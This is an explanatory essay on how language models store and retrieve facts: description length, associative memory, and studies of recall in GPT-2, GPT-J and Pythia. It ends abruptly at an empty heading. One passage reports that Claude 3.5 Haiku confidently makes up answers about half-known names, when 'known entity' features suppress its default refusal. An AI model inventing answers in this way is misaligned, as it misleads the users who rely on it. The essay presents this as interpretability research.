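# Explaining how a neural network looks up stored facts without listing the facts

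## Lookup tables, their contents and the length of an explanation

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Training on large amounts of text teaches it facts as well as grammar, so it can correctly pair athletes with sports, countries with capitals and books with authors. Many of these facts can't be derived from a rule. Nothing in the name George Brett implies baseball, so a network that reliably completes "George Brett plays the sport of" correctly must store the pairing somewhere in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs from those parameters and the computations they produce. Researchers in the field have to decide whether an explanation of stored facts must include the facts themselves or can just describe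 how the network finds them.

A lookup table is a list that pairs each key with a value, with no rule that yields the value from the key. A small example is a table of 1,500 athletes who each play baseball, basketball or American football, taken from a Google DeepMind experiment on how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports. Here the keys are names and the values are sports. One key with its value, such as George Brett with baseball, is an entry, and all the entries together are the contents. The retrieval mechanism is the series of steps that turns a key into its stored value. Many entries share the same steps, so the steps that produce baseball for George Brett also produce basketball for Tim Duncan. Enumeration means writing out every entry. Google DeepMind's general definition of fact lookup allows a name to have several values, such as a team and a sport, but one sport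 per name is enough here.

Suppose that the three sports are equally likely and that a name gives no hint of the sport. Picking out one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits, as Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, shows by numbering the options and writing the number in binary. With three options that is about 1.585 bits, and 1,500 values take about 2,377 bits, a little under 300 bytes. The rule for using the table, "find the name, return the sport", takes one line. (The 2,377 bits cover the values only. Whoever receives them must already have the 1,500 names in an agreed order.)

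### How, which and why

One can ask how the network retrieves an entry, which entries it holds, and why training put them there. Somebody who knows only the retrieval rule can describe how the network looks up every entry, but has just a one-in-three chance of guessing Tim Duncan's sport correctly. It is also possible to predict the output for every name from a printout of all 1,500 entries without knowing which parts of the network produce it.

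Explaining why the entries are there requires looking at the training data. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest influence functions as one approach, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. They add that this would reveal little about a network trained on the table itself, since its training data and its contents are the same list. It could be more informative for a language model that memorised the sports as a by-product of learning to predict text.

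Whether explaining how a network looks up facts counts as understanding depends on what the understanding is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. In the case of the athlete table, predicting the output for an arbitrary name requires the entry for that name, but another goal, such as finding out which layers to leave alone when modifying the network, might not require any entries. The review also reserves the word "mechanistic" for work on how networks generalise, meaning how they perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. A table without a rule provides no basis for generalising, so it is at the edge of what the field studies.

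### How a transformer can hold a table

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which starts as a fixed code for that token. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Because blocks add to the total rather than overwriting it, information from an early block can survive to the output.

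A block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much to take from each earlier one and copies a weighted mixture across. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. After the last block, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

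Looking up facts about an athlete requires both parts of the name. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, and only the combination identifies the basketball player. In Google DeepMind's account, early attention layers combine the name's tokens at the last token. Several MLP layers then convert the combination into a vector that represents the athlete's attributes, including the sport. Later attention layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the next word. The lookup happens in the MLP layers, which is why researchers often describe them as a store of facts.

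A lookup table would be easy to interpret if each entry had its own neuron, such as one that fired only for Michael Jordan. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) considers this design for a network that memorises passages of text, with one neuron to detect each passage, and rejects it as extremely inefficient. Superposition is more likely. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of neural networks, describes superposition as the hypothesis that a network represents more features of the data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own weighted combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, so two features that are active together can interfere. Memorised items largely avoid this problem because only one of them applies at a time. In very small networks with limited training data, Anthropic found that those that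 overfitted (matched their training examples without learning what the examples had in common) stored individual data points in superposition, while networks with more data stored general features. This result comes from toy models, and Anthropic calls the investigation very preliminary. If large models do something similar, no single place in the network corresponds to a row of the table, so a researcher cannot read the entries directly.

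### Description length and the counting argument

The comparison between one line and 2,377 bits relies on description length, an idea from information theory. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a general-purpose programming language and measure the information in a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, a loop that prints "1" ten thousand times. The shortest program for the results of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly contain the whole string and an instruction to print it. Such a string is incompressible, meaning it has no description much shorter than itself.

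Most strings are incompressible, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one by more than c bits requires a description of fewer than n − c bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 such descriptions. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings can be shortened this much. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

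The same is true of the athletes. There are 3^1500, or roughly 2^2377, ways to assign three sports to 1,500 names. In any language fixed in advance, fewer than one in a million of these tables has a description more than 20 bits shorter than 2,377 bits. A cleverer method of description wouldn't change this, because the only requirement is that different tables have different descriptions.

The code has to be chosen in advance because, as Grünwald points out, after seeing the data one can always invent a code that writes that particular data set as "1", which moves all the information into the code. The choice among ordinary programming languages matters less for long strings. One can translate any program from one language to another by adding a translator of fixed length, so the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string. That constant is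 negligible for a long string, but the translator could easily be longer than a table of 300 bytes. Grünwald gives the same warning about small data sets. Lengths for something as small as the athlete table only mean much relative to other lengths in the same language.

No program can compute the shortest description of every string. A researcher can prove that a table is compressible by producing a shorter description of it, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The athlete table is assumed to be incompressible, but a real table may not be. For example, if half the athletes played baseball and a quarter played each of the other two sports, the average size would drop to 1.5 bits per athlete and the total to about 2,250 bits. Names also carry some information about the sport, since Google DeepMind found that the last token of an athlete's name alone predicts the sport somewhat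 better than an uninformed guess does.

### The rule and what is left over

Regularities like these enter a description as a rule, and the theory of minimum description length, which Grünwald's tutorial introduces, gives a way to account for them. It splits a description into two parts:

total length = length of the rule + length of the data given the rule

A good rule makes the sum small. Grünwald's example is a table that lists the heights from which an object was dropped and the time each fall took. One can describe the times by stating Newton's law with its coefficients and then listing how far each measured time differs from the predicted one. The differences are small, so they take few bits, and the whole description is much shorter than the raw table.

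For the athletes, the rule "find the name, return the sport" takes 248 bits at eight bits per character. Given the rule, the values take another 2,377 bits, about nine-tenths of the total, because the rule does nothing to narrow down which sport goes with which name. With a million athletes, the rule stays at 248 bits while the values grow to nearly 1.6 million, and the rule's share falls below 0.02 per cent. In an imaginary league where everyone with a surname from A to H plays baseball, everyone from I to P plays basketball and the rest play football, the rule would take a sentence or two and the values would need no further bits.

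Declaring the whole table to be the rule would leave the total unchanged, because the second part would shrink to zero but the first would grow by the same 2,377 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi deal with this case by requiring the shortest of all the rules that achieve the smallest total. For a table without a pattern, that rule specifies little more than that there are 1,500 values of three kinds, and everything else counts as remainder.

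They call the first part meaningful information and the second accidental. The names suit their example, a record of observations of heavenly bodies, where the first part contains the laws of gravity and the second contains measurement errors, which an astronomer wants to discard. In the athlete table, however, the "accidental" part consists of the facts, which are what someone asking the network about Tim Duncan wants.

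The minimum description length applies to the network as well as to explanations of it. The network's architecture and parameters together also describe the table, so if the network gets the sport right for all 1,500 entries and the table has no pattern, they must contain about 2,377 bits of information about it. Training can spread this information over thousands of neurons but can't reduce the amount required.

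Much of the hope for mechanistic interpretability rests on a comparison with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. Programmers can understand a program without listing what it does on every input, because the code is a far shorter description of the same behaviour, and Olah thinks researchers can aim for the same with networks. A program that adds numbers is far shorter than a list of sums, but a program that returns athletes' sports contains the list of athletes and their sports. Olah does not promise that explanations of networks will be short, and expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

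There are four views on how far retrieval can be explained without listing the stored facts. The first is that researchers need to understand only how the looked-up values appear inside the network and what later layers do with them, not the individual entries. The second is that a pure lookup has nothing to explain except its entries, so the only complete interpretation is to list them all. The third applies this reasoning to the whole network, so a full explanation would be about as long as the network itself. The fourth is that incompressibility depends on what the explainer already knows, so facts that are random to one explainer can have a short description for another who has a good model of the world.

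## The view that understanding retrieval is enough

The view that researchers can understand fact lookup without listing the individual facts grew out of a broader complaint that nobody can yet explain how language models work at all. One interpretability researcher, thinking about OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar has no idea how a metal box could move by itself, and a complete list of its plates and cables would not help him. He would learn much more from the principle of the combustion engine, in which fuel burns in a closed cylinder and the expanding gas pushes a piston.

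By this standard, people understand how GPT-4 talks once they can write a rough program by hand, without training it, that could also talk. The program could include a table of athletes with its rows left blank. The researcher therefore thinks that until people have this understanding, it is too early to describe every part of a network to check that each one is safe, or to worry about how long an explanation must be to be accurate.

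The comparison suits some questions better than others. Knowing how an engine works fully answers the scholar's question, because any working engine will move the car, but someone who understands how a network looks up facts still may not know which facts it holds.

### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also prefer principles to contents, but they look for the principles in training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on a deep learning course can understand them. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, so in a sense they have a complete description of the network, but they still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

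Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and however many rules a player has learned, there is still a lot to learn about how to play better. Everyday knowledge is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and none of this follows from a principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about each. A system that performs as well as people do must learn this information from the world and store it. Even for networks that only classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, Lillicrap and Kording report that compression methods can't readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and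 people can't understand the compressed networks.

They propose dividing the description into two parts. The first covers the architecture, the learning rule, the optimisation method and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), all of which fit into short equations. The second is the data, which nobody can describe compactly. Someone who has the first part can adapt it to a new problem and predict the effect of a change, whereas the trained weights alone allow little except running the network on the task it already performs.

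In the athletes example, the recipe would be a transformer trained to predict the next token on text that mentions George Brett. This explains how the network learned to pair Brett with baseball, but explains little about how it retrieves the pairing. Networks trained with the same recipe could store the pairing in one layer or in ten. The car argument requires an explanation at a level between the recipe and the weights, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists. They describe an "intermediate language" in which people could write a powerful network without a learning procedure, which is much the same idea as the hand-written program that can talk. They point out that nobody has such a language even for artificial networks.

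They also question a popular analogy with physics. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly. Each cell in a brain may be unique and still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. They conclude that a compact model couldn't perform tasks in an environment that has no compact description. This is a good argument against a short program that contains everything GPT-4 has learned. It is a weaker argument against a short program with an empty table, which only has to work once somebody fills in the table. The entries in a lookup table are also interchangeable in one respect, as atoms are, since swapping the sports of two athletes leaves the retrieval rule unchanged.

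### A lookup table in a single matrix

A linear associative memory is a simple system for which a full account of retrieval needs no entries. It stores N entries in one matrix. Each entry has a key vector kᵢ, which could stand for an athlete's name, and a value vector vᵢ, which could stand for a sport:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Each term is a grid of numbers, in which every number is the product of one coordinate of the value and one coordinate of the key. Storing a new entry means adding its grid to the others, so no part of W belongs to one athlete alone. To look up athlete j, the system multiplies W by kⱼ:

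W kⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + the sum over all other entries i of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

The dot product kᵢ·kⱼ measures how much two keys overlap. If every key has length 1, then kⱼ·kⱼ is 1 and the first term is the stored value. The rest, called crosstalk, is the sum of the other values, each multiplied by its key's overlap with kⱼ. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, so a query with the first returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. Keys at right angles produce no crosstalk, but a d-dimensional space can hold at most d such keys.

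Random keys in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The overlap between two random keys of length 1 is zero on average, and its square is 1/d on average. If the values also have length 1, the N − 1 other entries each add 1/d to the expected squared length of the crosstalk, because the products between different entries average out to zero. The typical size of the crosstalk is therefore

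√((N − 1)/d)

which is about 0.31 for 100 entries in 1,000 dimensions, or less than a third of the length of the stored value.

The system can turn the output back into a sport by scoring each sport on how much its value vector overlaps with the output and picking the highest score. If the three sports' value vectors are at right angles to each other and 100 athletes are divided about equally among the sports, the correct sport scores about 1 and the others about 0, with a typical error of 0.18 in each score. The system then picks a wrong sport about once in 10,000 lookups. With all 1,500 athletes in the same 1,000 dimensions, the crosstalk grows to 1.22, which is longer than the stored value, and about a quarter of lookups return the wrong sport. Reducing the crosstalk to 0.31 again would take about 15,000 dimensions.

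None of these calculations uses the sport of any particular athlete, and they apply equally to capitals or authors. They predict how the error rate rises as the table grows, but not which quarter of the athletes will be assigned the wrong sport, since that depends on the actual keys and values.

The MLP layers of a transformer have a similar form. One can treat each row of the first matrix as a key and the matching column of the second as a value, so that each neuron responds to its key and adds its value to the output. The non-linear function between the matrices can also remove crosstalk. In 1,000 dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.03, so a function that sets small overlaps to zero would remove nearly all of it. This design needs a neuron for every key, and Anthropic rejected it as inefficient. Trained networks do something messier, and Google DeepMind's researchers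 tried and failed to explain, in terms of individual neurons, how Pythia's MLP layers look up facts about athletes.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

In a language model, the key has two parts, a subject and a relation. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the model has to supply the attribute, Apple. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for where models store such facts. They corrupted the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original vectors at one place at a time to see which ones made the model answer correctly again. Their results pointed to MLP layers at the last token of the subject.

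Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, instead traced how information moves through the model to the answer. They used a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They found three steps.

The first step is enrichment, in which the model adds many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary and looked at the top 50. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share was close to half in the upper layers, compared with 4.1 per cent for GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent for GPT-J in the subject's initial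 vectors, averaged over its tokens. Most of the attributes came from early MLP layers. When they cancelled the updates from ten consecutive early MLP layers, the share of related tokens in GPT-2 fell by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent when they cancelled attention updates.

Next, attention carries the relation to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The subject's information follows in later layers. Geva and colleagues found this order by preventing the last position from attending to other tokens, in a window of nine layers at a time for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject tokens reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier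 layers.

In the last step, extraction, attention in the upper layers selects the attribute that fits the relation and copies it to the last position. In GPT-2, the attribute was the top token in at least one attention update for 68.2 per cent of prompts. Before extraction, it ranked about 1,000th on average among the roughly 50,000 tokens scored from the subject's vector, so attention does a good deal of selecting. These token scores only approximate what a vector contains, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

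This account covers Beats Music, Iron Man and subjects that nobody tested, without listing any of them. However, some of the parts that extract facts also seem to store them, which makes it harder to separate retrieval from contents. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one attention head (one of several units in an attention layer that copy information independently) had the pairing of subject and attribute in its own parameters. In GPT-2, these pairings were spread over 150 heads.

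Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined extraction in more detail, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, using a small set of prompts they wrote by hand. They found that several components each add to the scores of many possible answers, without first isolating the right attribute, and the correct answer scores highest because most of them support it. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", some attention heads read from the name and raise the scores of things connected with Bryant, such as basketball and the NBA. Others read from the relation and raise the scores of sports in general, including basketball, tennis and golf. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of sports in general.

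Chughtai and colleagues give the toy example of a network that has to determine whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add one point if the number is even, add another if it is divisible by 3, and answer yes if the total exceeds 1.5, which requires passing both checks. The researchers suggest that combining several shallow computations like these may be easier for networks than building one long one.

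### What later work changed

The three steps were still the standard starting point in 2026. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a closely related account canonical and lists refinements to it. In one, researchers isolated the information about a relation at the last token and inserted it into a different prompt. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still explains factual recall through MLP layers that first combine features and then retrieve facts, though it uses an idealised case that ignores superposition.

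The location of the lookup varied between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the blocking experiments on several model families. In most GPT models and in LLaMA 3.1 8B, blocking early MLP layers did the most damage to recall. In most Qwen models and in the smaller LLaMA 3.2 3B, early attention layers were central. One DeepSeek model, built on Qwen, relied on both.

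Findings about how many layers help retrieve a single fact have also changed how researchers understand retrieval. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German). They first froze the vectors at the subject's tokens after a given layer, so that later layers couldn't change them, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

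They then searched for the layers that had to process the subject before that point. To bypass a layer, they fed it the vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates and passed Merkel's vector directly to a later layer. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the bypassed layer. The remaining sequence, counting the initial vector, averaged 5.91 in length in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. It skipped at least one layer in 33.1 per cent of cases in LLaMA and 78.6 per cent in Qwen. So the model uses several layers to retrieve a fact, but not necessarily all of them.

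For about four facts in five, a different sequence of layers also worked. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper in the network, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of one sequence to the end of another and get the correct answer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common belief that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". They found the alternative sequences only by intervening, so they don't know whether the models use them in normal operation. Their method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate the MLP's contribution from attention's.

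These corrections do not much damage the view that understanding retrieval is enough. The sequence of enriching the subject and then extracting an attribute has held up better than claims about which layers are involved, which can differ between models. A researcher who wants to intervene on a particular model still needs the details of that model, and the redundancy makes them harder to establish.

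### Predictions that cover every entry

One test of whether an account of retrieval amounts to understanding is what it predicts about facts nobody has listed. Since some heads extract a subject's attributes whatever the question, the work on additive recall predicts fairly directly that attributes irrelevant to the question should score highly. Chughtai and colleagues found that a head in Pythia raised the score of basketball even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". They also found that other facts about the subject and other answers to the same sort of question, though wrong, ranked near the top of the model's outputs.

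In a better-known case, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023, language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The associative memory has the same limitation. Querying W with the key for an athlete returns the sport, but if keys and values are unrelated, querying it with a value returns only crosstalk, with a typical length of about 0.32 for 100 entries in 1,000 dimensions. The information is in the matrix, because multiplying the value by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns exchanged) would return the key plus some crosstalk. But a system that only multiplies by W can't use the information in that direction.

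Chughtai and colleagues give a similar explanation for transformers, and describe the stored facts as asymmetric lookup tables. Training on "A is B" strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that extract B from it. Neither change helps the model answer a prompt that begins with B. Modern models also use different matrices to read input tokens and to compute output scores, so they represent A differently as an input than as an output. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence indirect and suggestive. Researchers knew about the failure before anyone explained it this way, so it supports the explanation less than a successful prediction would. Still, the explanation applies to every fact that a model has seen in only one direction.

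Fact editing tests the account by changing an entry. In the associative memory, one can replace the value for kⱼ with a new value v* by adding a single grid of numbers to the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − W kⱼ)kⱼᵀ

The edited memory returns exactly v* for kⱼ. The output for any other key changes in proportion to its overlap with kⱼ. With random keys in 1,000 dimensions and 100 entries, the typical change is about 0.05, which is too small to alter many answers. The output for a similar key would change more, so an edit to one athlete's entry might affect another athlete whose key points in nearly the same direction. The person making the edit needs to know kⱼ, the old output and the new value, but none of the other 99 entries.

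Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes a transformer's weights in much this way, and they later extended the approach to 10,000 facts. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the best layers to edit are often not those where tracing methods locate the fact, even though ROME's success had seemed to confirm that Meng and colleagues had found where the facts were. Chughtai and colleagues mention another researcher's suggestion that an edit may only add a "loud" new fact to the model. If so, the old entry might still be there, and a correct answer after editing would be little evidence of how the model had stored the original fact.

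Hochman and colleagues suggest a reason for the mismatch. If several layers have to transform the subject's vector before the attribute is available, an edit can succeed at any necessary stage, including one that doesn't store the fact. This explanation is plausible and fits their results, but they didn't edit any facts to test it. Researchers could often change the answer before they could explain why their chosen location worked, so an account of retrieval can be useful even when it is incomplete.

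Hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up an answer, is another example. In March 2025 Anthropic described a mechanism behind some hallucinations in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. Other features, called "known entity" features, respond to familiar people and things and suppress the tendency to decline. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented name. When a name is familiar but the model hasn't stored the fact the user wants, the known entity features still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated these features for an invented person, the model made up an answer about that person too.

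This mechanism predicts that models will hallucinate more about half-known names than about completely unknown ones. The prediction requires no list of names, and a developer could monitor the relevant features for any name a user types. The mechanism shows only that a model's tendency to answer does not always match whether it has stored the answer. Whether its answer about a half-known person is false depends on which facts it has stored.

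### Whether a short sketch exists

All of these examples concern factual recall, one of the simpler things language models do. The car argument calls for an explanation of how GPT-4 can talk, and one researcher replies that there may be no short and illuminating one. Unlike a combustion engine, a language model may not have a few key parts that explain the rest. The researcher guesses that there is a rough sketch close to what the argument calls for, but that it would explain disappointingly little. There might also be a tremendously complicated account that would be illuminating to anyone who could take it all in.

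The same researcher thinks that starting with the small parts of a network might not avoid the problem. To explain how GPT-4 talks from the bottom up, one might have to be able to explain arbitrary parts of it to a high degree of accuracy, which is close to the complete inventory that the car argument set out to avoid. For now, this researcher finds it more promising to start with broad questions and work down. (A separate objection, that the length to worry about is that of an explanation of the network's behaviour on all its training data, belongs with the view that a full explanation is about as long as the network.)

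The dispute could be settled for small models by trying to rewrite one as readable code, with lookup tables where necessary, and seeing whether the result feels like an explanation. Researchers have trained models with only one or two layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters writes mostly grammatical English and remembers its characters' names, but its plots don't make sense. In one story, a girl goes for a walk and is soon flying through the sky without explanation. A two-layer model does noticeably better.

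Expectations for this project differ. One estimate is that automatically translating such a model would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. The one-layer model takes up only 42 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the code might well be larger than the network. Another participant in the debate expects the one-layer model to consist mainly of statistics about which words tend to follow which, plus slightly more complicated rules of the same kind. The model would then work on a very simple principle, looking at the last few words and finding likely successors. Almost everything else would be in the tables. Someone who knew only the principle could write a program with the same structure but couldn't get it to tell a story about Chloe.

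## The view that a pure lookup has nothing to explain but its entries

Describing recall as enrichment followed by extraction doesn't explain how the lookup turns a name into facts about the person. In December 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts about their attempt to explain this neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, for the 1,500 athletes. They gave up after six or seven person-months. In the fourth post they argue that the failure isn't very surprising, because if the facts have nothing in common, the steps between name and sport have no meaning of their own.

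### Narrowing the model down to five layers

The researchers took a larger set of athletes from Wikidata and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. Google DeepMind points out that this kind of filter lets in lucky guesses. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and guessed their sports at random, it would get about 333 right. The 50 per cent threshold reduces the problem, because the model is rarely that confident when it guesses.

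They then removed as much of the model as they could. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier, which scores each sport by a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. They also deleted the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. The remaining MLP layers still gave the right sport for up to 94 per cent of athletes, or 85 per cent if the classifier read the vector after layer 6. For names of two tokens, the researchers could also replace the earliest layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

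This left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which receive the sum of two vectors and return one of three sports. The layers gave the correct sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of names.

No single neuron that reads the summed names can respond to all the basketball players and to nobody else. Suppose a neuron receives inputs *a* from "Michael", *b* from "Jordan", *c* from "Tim" and *d* from "Duncan". Michael Jordan then gives *a* + *b* and Tim Duncan gives *c* + *d*. The swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, give *a* + *d* and *c* + *b*, which have the same combined total as the players' sums. If both players' sums exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the swapped sums must exceed it too.

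### One step or two

Google DeepMind tested two explanations of how the five layers get around this. The simpler one is single-step detokenization, which means turning tokens into the thing they jointly name in one step. A neuron that computes ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone without both names. One such neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so under this hypothesis each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but different neurons would make different mistakes, and their contributions to the right answer would add up. All the neurons would take the name's tokens as direct input, and the same ones would supply every fact about an athlete.

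The evidence went against this. The researchers cut the direct connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with an average. This should do no harm if the layers work in parallel, but performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. The test isn't conclusive, since layer 2 might apply a fixed change to the name vectors that later layers have adapted to. The researchers also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

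A third test measured where the two names are combined. For a neuron's average activation E, the researchers computed

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

This measure is zero for a neuron that just adds the names up, and positive for one that responds to their combination. For the neurons feeding the attention head that reads off the sport, the researchers compared the combining those neurons did with the total that reached the head. The median share was about 23 per cent, so earlier neurons had already done much of the combining. The researchers are wary of this result because the experiment involved many subjective choices.

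Their other hypothesis, hash and lookup, has two stages. Early layers turn each name into a code, or hash, that is nearly unrelated to the code for any other name, even one that shares a surname. Later layers map the codes to sports. Once the codes are nearly at right angles, a single neuron can respond to all the basketball players without responding to Michael Duncan.

The hashing stage contains some information about sports and treats real names differently from invented ones, contrary to the strong form of the hashing hypothesis. The researchers trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the names to predict the sport from each layer, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was about 50 per cent on the summed name vectors, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, rather than staying at chance and then jumping. Known names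 also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames.

Another result was more favourable. The MLP outputs went 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards breaking the additive relation between real and swapped names, compared with only 20 to 40 per cent for randomly initialised layers. Training had apparently made the layers better at separating names that share a token. That leaves a weaker hypothesis, that the early layers mostly hash but also pick up some information about the sport. Google DeepMind thinks the evidence broadly supports this hypothesis but found it extremely hard to falsify.

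One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable meaning. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of what it does is strengthen information that earlier layers computed, so it doesn't explain how the model recognised the players in the first place. It also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

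### The argument from microfeatures

Google DeepMind's fourth post moves from this model to lookups in general. It covers pure memorisation, a task in which seen examples don't help with unseen ones beyond base rates (how common each answer is). For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of property. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, belongs to one example or a few close ones, while a macrofeature, such as having the first name George, belongs to many. They illustrate the difference with red and blue points on a plane. If the colours form a checkerboard, the square a point falls in is a macrofeature that predicts its colour, even for a new point. If the colours are random, the only way to predict a point's colour is to know which point it is.

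The argument is that pure memorisation rules out relevant macrofeatures by definition, because a macrofeature that helped to predict the answer would also help with unseen examples. The network may still carry irrelevant ones. In Pythia, for example, the information that a first name is George survives through all five layers, but it is little help in predicting the sport. The states that determine the answer can therefore only be combinations of microfeatures. Interpretability researchers usually try to break a computation down into a circuit, a graph of simple operations whose intermediate results people can recognise. People cannot recognise arbitrary combinations of microfeatures as anything else, so the only circuit left is the trivial one that lists every input with its output.

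One can always describe a neuron in terms of microfeatures, as long as the list of inputs is finite. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

where is_LeBron_James is 1 for that name and 0 for all others. This is exact, but it is only a table of the neuron's outputs. Adding neurons together adds their tables. Suppose a second neuron outputs 1 for James and 3 for Judge. Subtracting it from the first gives +2 for James and −2 for Judge, which separates the two sports even though neither neuron represents basketball or baseball. Training finds a large number of such tables whose sum is right for every athlete.

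A table of each neuron's output for every input can also describe a network that generalises. For a neuron in an image classifier, however, "responds to a vertical edge on the left" summarises the table and is much more useful. According to Google DeepMind, no such summary is available in a pure memorisation task. The full table is also far too long. For 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, it uses 75 million numbers to explain 1,500 sports.

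### States without a meaning can still have a role

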